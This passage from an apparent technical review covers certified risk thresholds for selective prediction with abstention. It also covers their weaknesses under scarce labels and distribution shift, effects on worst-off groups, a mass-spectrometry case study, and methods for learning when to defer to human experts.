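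In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stops at the first one that fails. Each test can use the whole of $\delta$, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

A threshold that accepts very few inputs cannot pass even if it makes no errors. Certifying a risk of 2 percent with 95 percent confidence requires at least 149 accepted inputs with no errors, since $0.98^{149}$ is just below 0.05. Balaji therefore starts the sequence at a threshold that accepts enough inputs. The experiments used five scores to decide which written solutions to mathematics problems to accept from seven language models, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. For a target of three quarters of the model's usual error rate, average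 coverage rose from 5 percent with a Bonferroni correction to 16 percent with the ordered tests.

### Guarantees that hold by abstaining

With so few labels, a procedure often finds no threshold it can certify and rejects everything. The guarantee counts this as a success, because a system that accepts nothing makes no errors. If a procedure fails with probability at most $\delta$ and issues a certificate with probability $P$, then an issued certificate can be wrong with probability up to $\delta/P$. For $\delta = 0.10$ and $P = 0.20$, up to half of the issued certificates could be wrong.

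This happened in one of Balaji's simulations, in which the true risk was known. The Bonferroni procedure issued a certificate in 0.4 percent of the runs, and 69 percent of those certificates were wrong. Over all runs, the failure rate was about 0.3 percent, far below the permitted 10 percent. For most of the wrong certificates, the true risk exceeded the target only slightly, but a user sees only the issued certificates. A paper should therefore report how often its procedure issues one.

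Guarantees also differ in which error rate they limit. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) limits generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and predicted wrongly. At low coverage, the error rate among accepted predictions can therefore be much higher than the limit.

Other methods control the risk only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can give a threshold with a much higher risk. *LEC* (2025) gives this kind of guarantee for single models and for systems that route inputs between models. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains that the standard method assumes a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Selective prediction can violate this assumption, because rejecting a correct prediction raises the error rate among the rest. The paper's proposed correction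 depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration example is left out. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves its guarantee only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity, and recommends checking smaller samples by repeated splits.

### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, a task on which models are still often wrong. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses as a spectrum. From this spectrum, a neural network predicts a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers, each the probability that the molecule contains a certain substructure. The system then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match the fingerprint. A prediction counts as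 correct if the true molecule is in the top 1, 5 or 20, depending on the criterion.

Jürgens and colleagues compared scores computed from the candidate ranking, from the fingerprint and from the spectrum's distance to the training data. These are the normalized AURCs for an ensemble of five networks, where 0 is the best possible order and 1 is random:

| Score | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
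| Total uncertainty over candidates | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty over candidates | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.407 |
| Epistemic uncertainty over candidates | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| Highest candidate probability | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.498 |
| Variance of the top 20 candidates' ranks | 0.524 | 0.410 | 0.324 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.453 | 0.390 |
| Total uncertainty over the fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.911 |
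| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.928 | 0.893 |

Total uncertainty over the candidates had the lowest area for the top 1 and top 5, and it beat its aleatoric and epistemic parts in every column. This agrees with the result that conditional risk gives the best order for rejection. The fingerprint scores were close to random because they measure uncertainty about the fingerprint rather than about which candidate is correct. A network can be sure of the fingerprint when several candidates share most of it, or unsure when only one candidate comes close. For the top 20, counting the candidates worked better than epistemic uncertainty, so the length of the list accounts for much of the difference in risk there.

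They then ran Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm with $\delta = 0.001$ on half of the test set and checked the thresholds on the other half. A transformer ensemble, which was more accurate than the networks in the table, gave these results:

| Risk limit | Top 1: coverage, risk | Top 5: coverage, risk | Top 20: coverage, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | 7.7%, 6.8% | 15.5%, 6.7% |
| 20% | 5.1%, 13.1% | 15.0%, 17.0% | 42.5%, 17.4% |
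| 50% | 18.3%, 47.6% | 55.8%, 47.1% | 99.97%, 42.8% |

The risk was below the limit at every point evaluated, but a strict limit left few usable answers. A laboratory that wants a spectrum matched to a single molecule, with at most a 20 percent chance of error, would get an answer for one spectrum in twenty.

The check is also easier than real use. Both halves come from the same test set, whose 17,556 spectra cover only 2,998 molecules. Errors on spectra of the same molecule are probably related, but the binomial formula treats them as independent. The true molecule is always among the candidates, which a laboratory studying unknown compounds cannot assume.

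### When the data change

A risk guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose 90 percent of the scans a model accepts come from hospital A, where it misreads 1 percent of them, and 10 percent come from hospital B, where it misreads 11 percent. The overall risk is 2 percent. If hospital B later supplies half of the accepted scans, the risk rises to 6 percent, although the model, the threshold and the risk at each hospital have not changed.

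More calibration data from the original mix would not help with distribution shift. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap between a selective classifier and a perfect ordering by a sum of five terms. A larger calibration set reduces the term for sampling error but not the separate term for practical problems such as shift.

Balaji measured how badly a threshold can fail on a new task. He took the scores and thresholds from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept them fixed while the same models answered questions about science, common sense and logic. The target error rate for accepted answers was each model's usual error rate on GSM8K. The new task was harder than this target allowed for in 45 of the 72 combinations of model, task and score. In 40 of those 45, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target, by up to 28 percentage points. The error rate among accepted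 answers stayed within the target in all 27 combinations where the new task was easier.

Part of this failure was inevitable because a harder task produces more errors, but the scores also lost most of their usefulness for identifying errors. Abstaining typically reduced the error rate among accepted answers only to 94 percent of the rate for all answers.

A threshold can also fail when the system starts to use the score in a new way. In another of Balaji's experiments, a model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This favours wrong solutions that happen to score well, and the thresholds had been set on solutions that were not selected by score. For one model and score, the error rate among accepted solutions rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target as the number of solutions grew from 1 to 32. Recalibrating on selected solutions restored the guarantee,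 but in three of the four main cases it reduced coverage to 0.5 percent or less.

To check a threshold after such a change, a user needs fresh labels for a random sample of accepted inputs. For a 2 percent limit, the sample must again have at least 149 inputs, even if it contains no errors. *ShiftGuard* includes no experiments on shifted data.

### Gains on average and losses in a group

The error rate for some groups of patients can also be much higher than the overall limit. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 1,000 accepted scans come from patients with a rare condition, and the model misreads 10 of them, or 20 percent. If it misreads only 1 percent of the other scans, the overall limit is still 2.9 percent. Certifying the group separately takes many more labels, because even with no errors among the 50 scans, the 95 percent upper limit for the group would be 5.8 percent.

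Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether abstaining helps every group. They used five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may rely on the tube and miss untreated patients. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, cutting coverage to one half raised accuracy for the worst group from 65 to 75 percent and for the next-worst group from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

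On CelebA, where the task is to classify people's hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. This happens when a model is more confident in its errors in a group than in its correct predictions. Suppose a group has 60 correct predictions and 40 errors, and a threshold removes 40 of the correct predictions but only 10 of the errors. Accuracy in that group falls from 60 to 40 percent, even if the same threshold raises accuracy for everyone else.

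Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, and abstaining then raised accuracy in every group. The training method requires knowing each person's group, which is not always possible. Angelopoulos has since extended risk control to several requirements at once, and uses it to correct bias in predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups by race and sex. That experiment does not test abstention, so it does not show how much a separate limit for each group would reduce coverage.

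### Deferring to an expert

When a model abstains, the input often goes to a human expert. Whether this reduces the total loss depends on the expert as well as the model. Let $T_{\text{model}}(x)$ and $T_{\text{expert}}(x)$ be their expected losses on input $x$, and let $c$ be the cost of asking. The system should defer when

$$T_{\text{expert}}(x) + c < T_{\text{model}}(x).$$

Suppose the model has a 0.30 probability of misreading each of two scans. One shows a pattern that any radiologist knows, and the other is hard even for a specialist. Asking a radiologist counts as 0.05 of an error.

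| | Familiar pattern | Hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Model's expected loss | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expert's expected loss | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Expert's loss plus cost | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Better choice | defer | keep |

A perfect measure of the model's conditional risk gives both scans the same value, so no threshold on it can separate them. The average loss is 0.30 if the model keeps both, 0.275 if it defers both, and 0.20 if it defers only the familiar one.

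Measuring epistemic uncertainty, as in the epistemic reject option of Franc and Paplham, solves this problem only if the expert predicts as well as someone who knows the true label distribution. Real experts make avoidable mistakes, and they may have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history. For both reasons, the regret is a poor estimate of how much better the expert would do than the model.

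### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer uses records of the expert's answers to train the model and the selector together. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed an influential version in 2020. Their network has one output for each class and an extra output for deferring, with all the outputs $s$ adding up to 1. For a training example with label $y$ and expert answer $m$, the loss is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}.$$

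The first term rewards the network for predicting the label, and the other rewards it for deferring when the expert was right. Averaged over many similar inputs, the class outputs have weights equal to the label probabilities $p(y)$, and the deferral output has a weight equal to the probability $h$ that the expert is right. The loss is smallest when the outputs are proportional to these weights:

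$$s_y = \frac{p(y)}{1+h}, \qquad s_{\text{defer}} = \frac{h}{1+h}.$$

The deferral output is therefore the largest exactly when $h$ exceeds the highest label probability, which is the correct rule if asking the expert carries no penalty. Suppose the label probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert is right 80 percent of the time on such inputs, the highest class output is 0.33 and the deferral output is 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the two outputs are 0.40 and 0.33, and the system predicts the label itself.

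The same formula gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, $h = s_{\text{defer}}/(1-s_{\text{defer}})$. If the network is imperfectly trained, this estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick addressed the problem in 2022 by training one yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the expert is right. Both methods learn about the experts in their training records, so either can lose its advantage if the staff or the patients change.

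### What a test of deferral has to record

A rejection curve assigns no loss to rejected inputs, so it cannot show whether deferral helps. Suppose a model working alone misreads 70 of 1,000 scans. With deferral, it reads 800 and sends the other 200 to radiologists. It misreads 20 of the 800, so its selective risk is 2.5 percent instead of 7 percent. It would have misread 50 of the 200 it deferred, so the ranking is good. But if the radiologists misread 60 of those 200, the clinic ends up with 80 errors instead of 70 and has also paid for 200 extra readings.

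A study can detect this only if it records the expert's answer to every deferred input and compares it with a label from another source. If the expert's own answer serves as the label, the expert will never appear to be wrong. The general doctors in the earlier melanoma example would look perfect by that standard, although specialists disagreed with many of them.

The study also needs expert answers for at least a random sample of the inputs the model kept. Without them, researchers can't tell whether the expert would have corrected the model's 20 remaining errors or added new ones. With them, researchers can compare the selector with simple alternatives, such as always asking the expert or deferring the same number of inputs at random.

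Experts should be tested under the conditions of real use. An expert who sees the model's prediction may follow it, and one who gets only difficult cases may become slower or less accurate than on an ordinary mix. A study should therefore record what the expert saw, how long each answer took and how many cases the expert handled. If the experts can take only a fixed number of cases and each costs the same, the best cases to defer are those with the largest $T_{\text{model}} - T_{\text{expert}}$, which may not be the ones on which the model is least certain.
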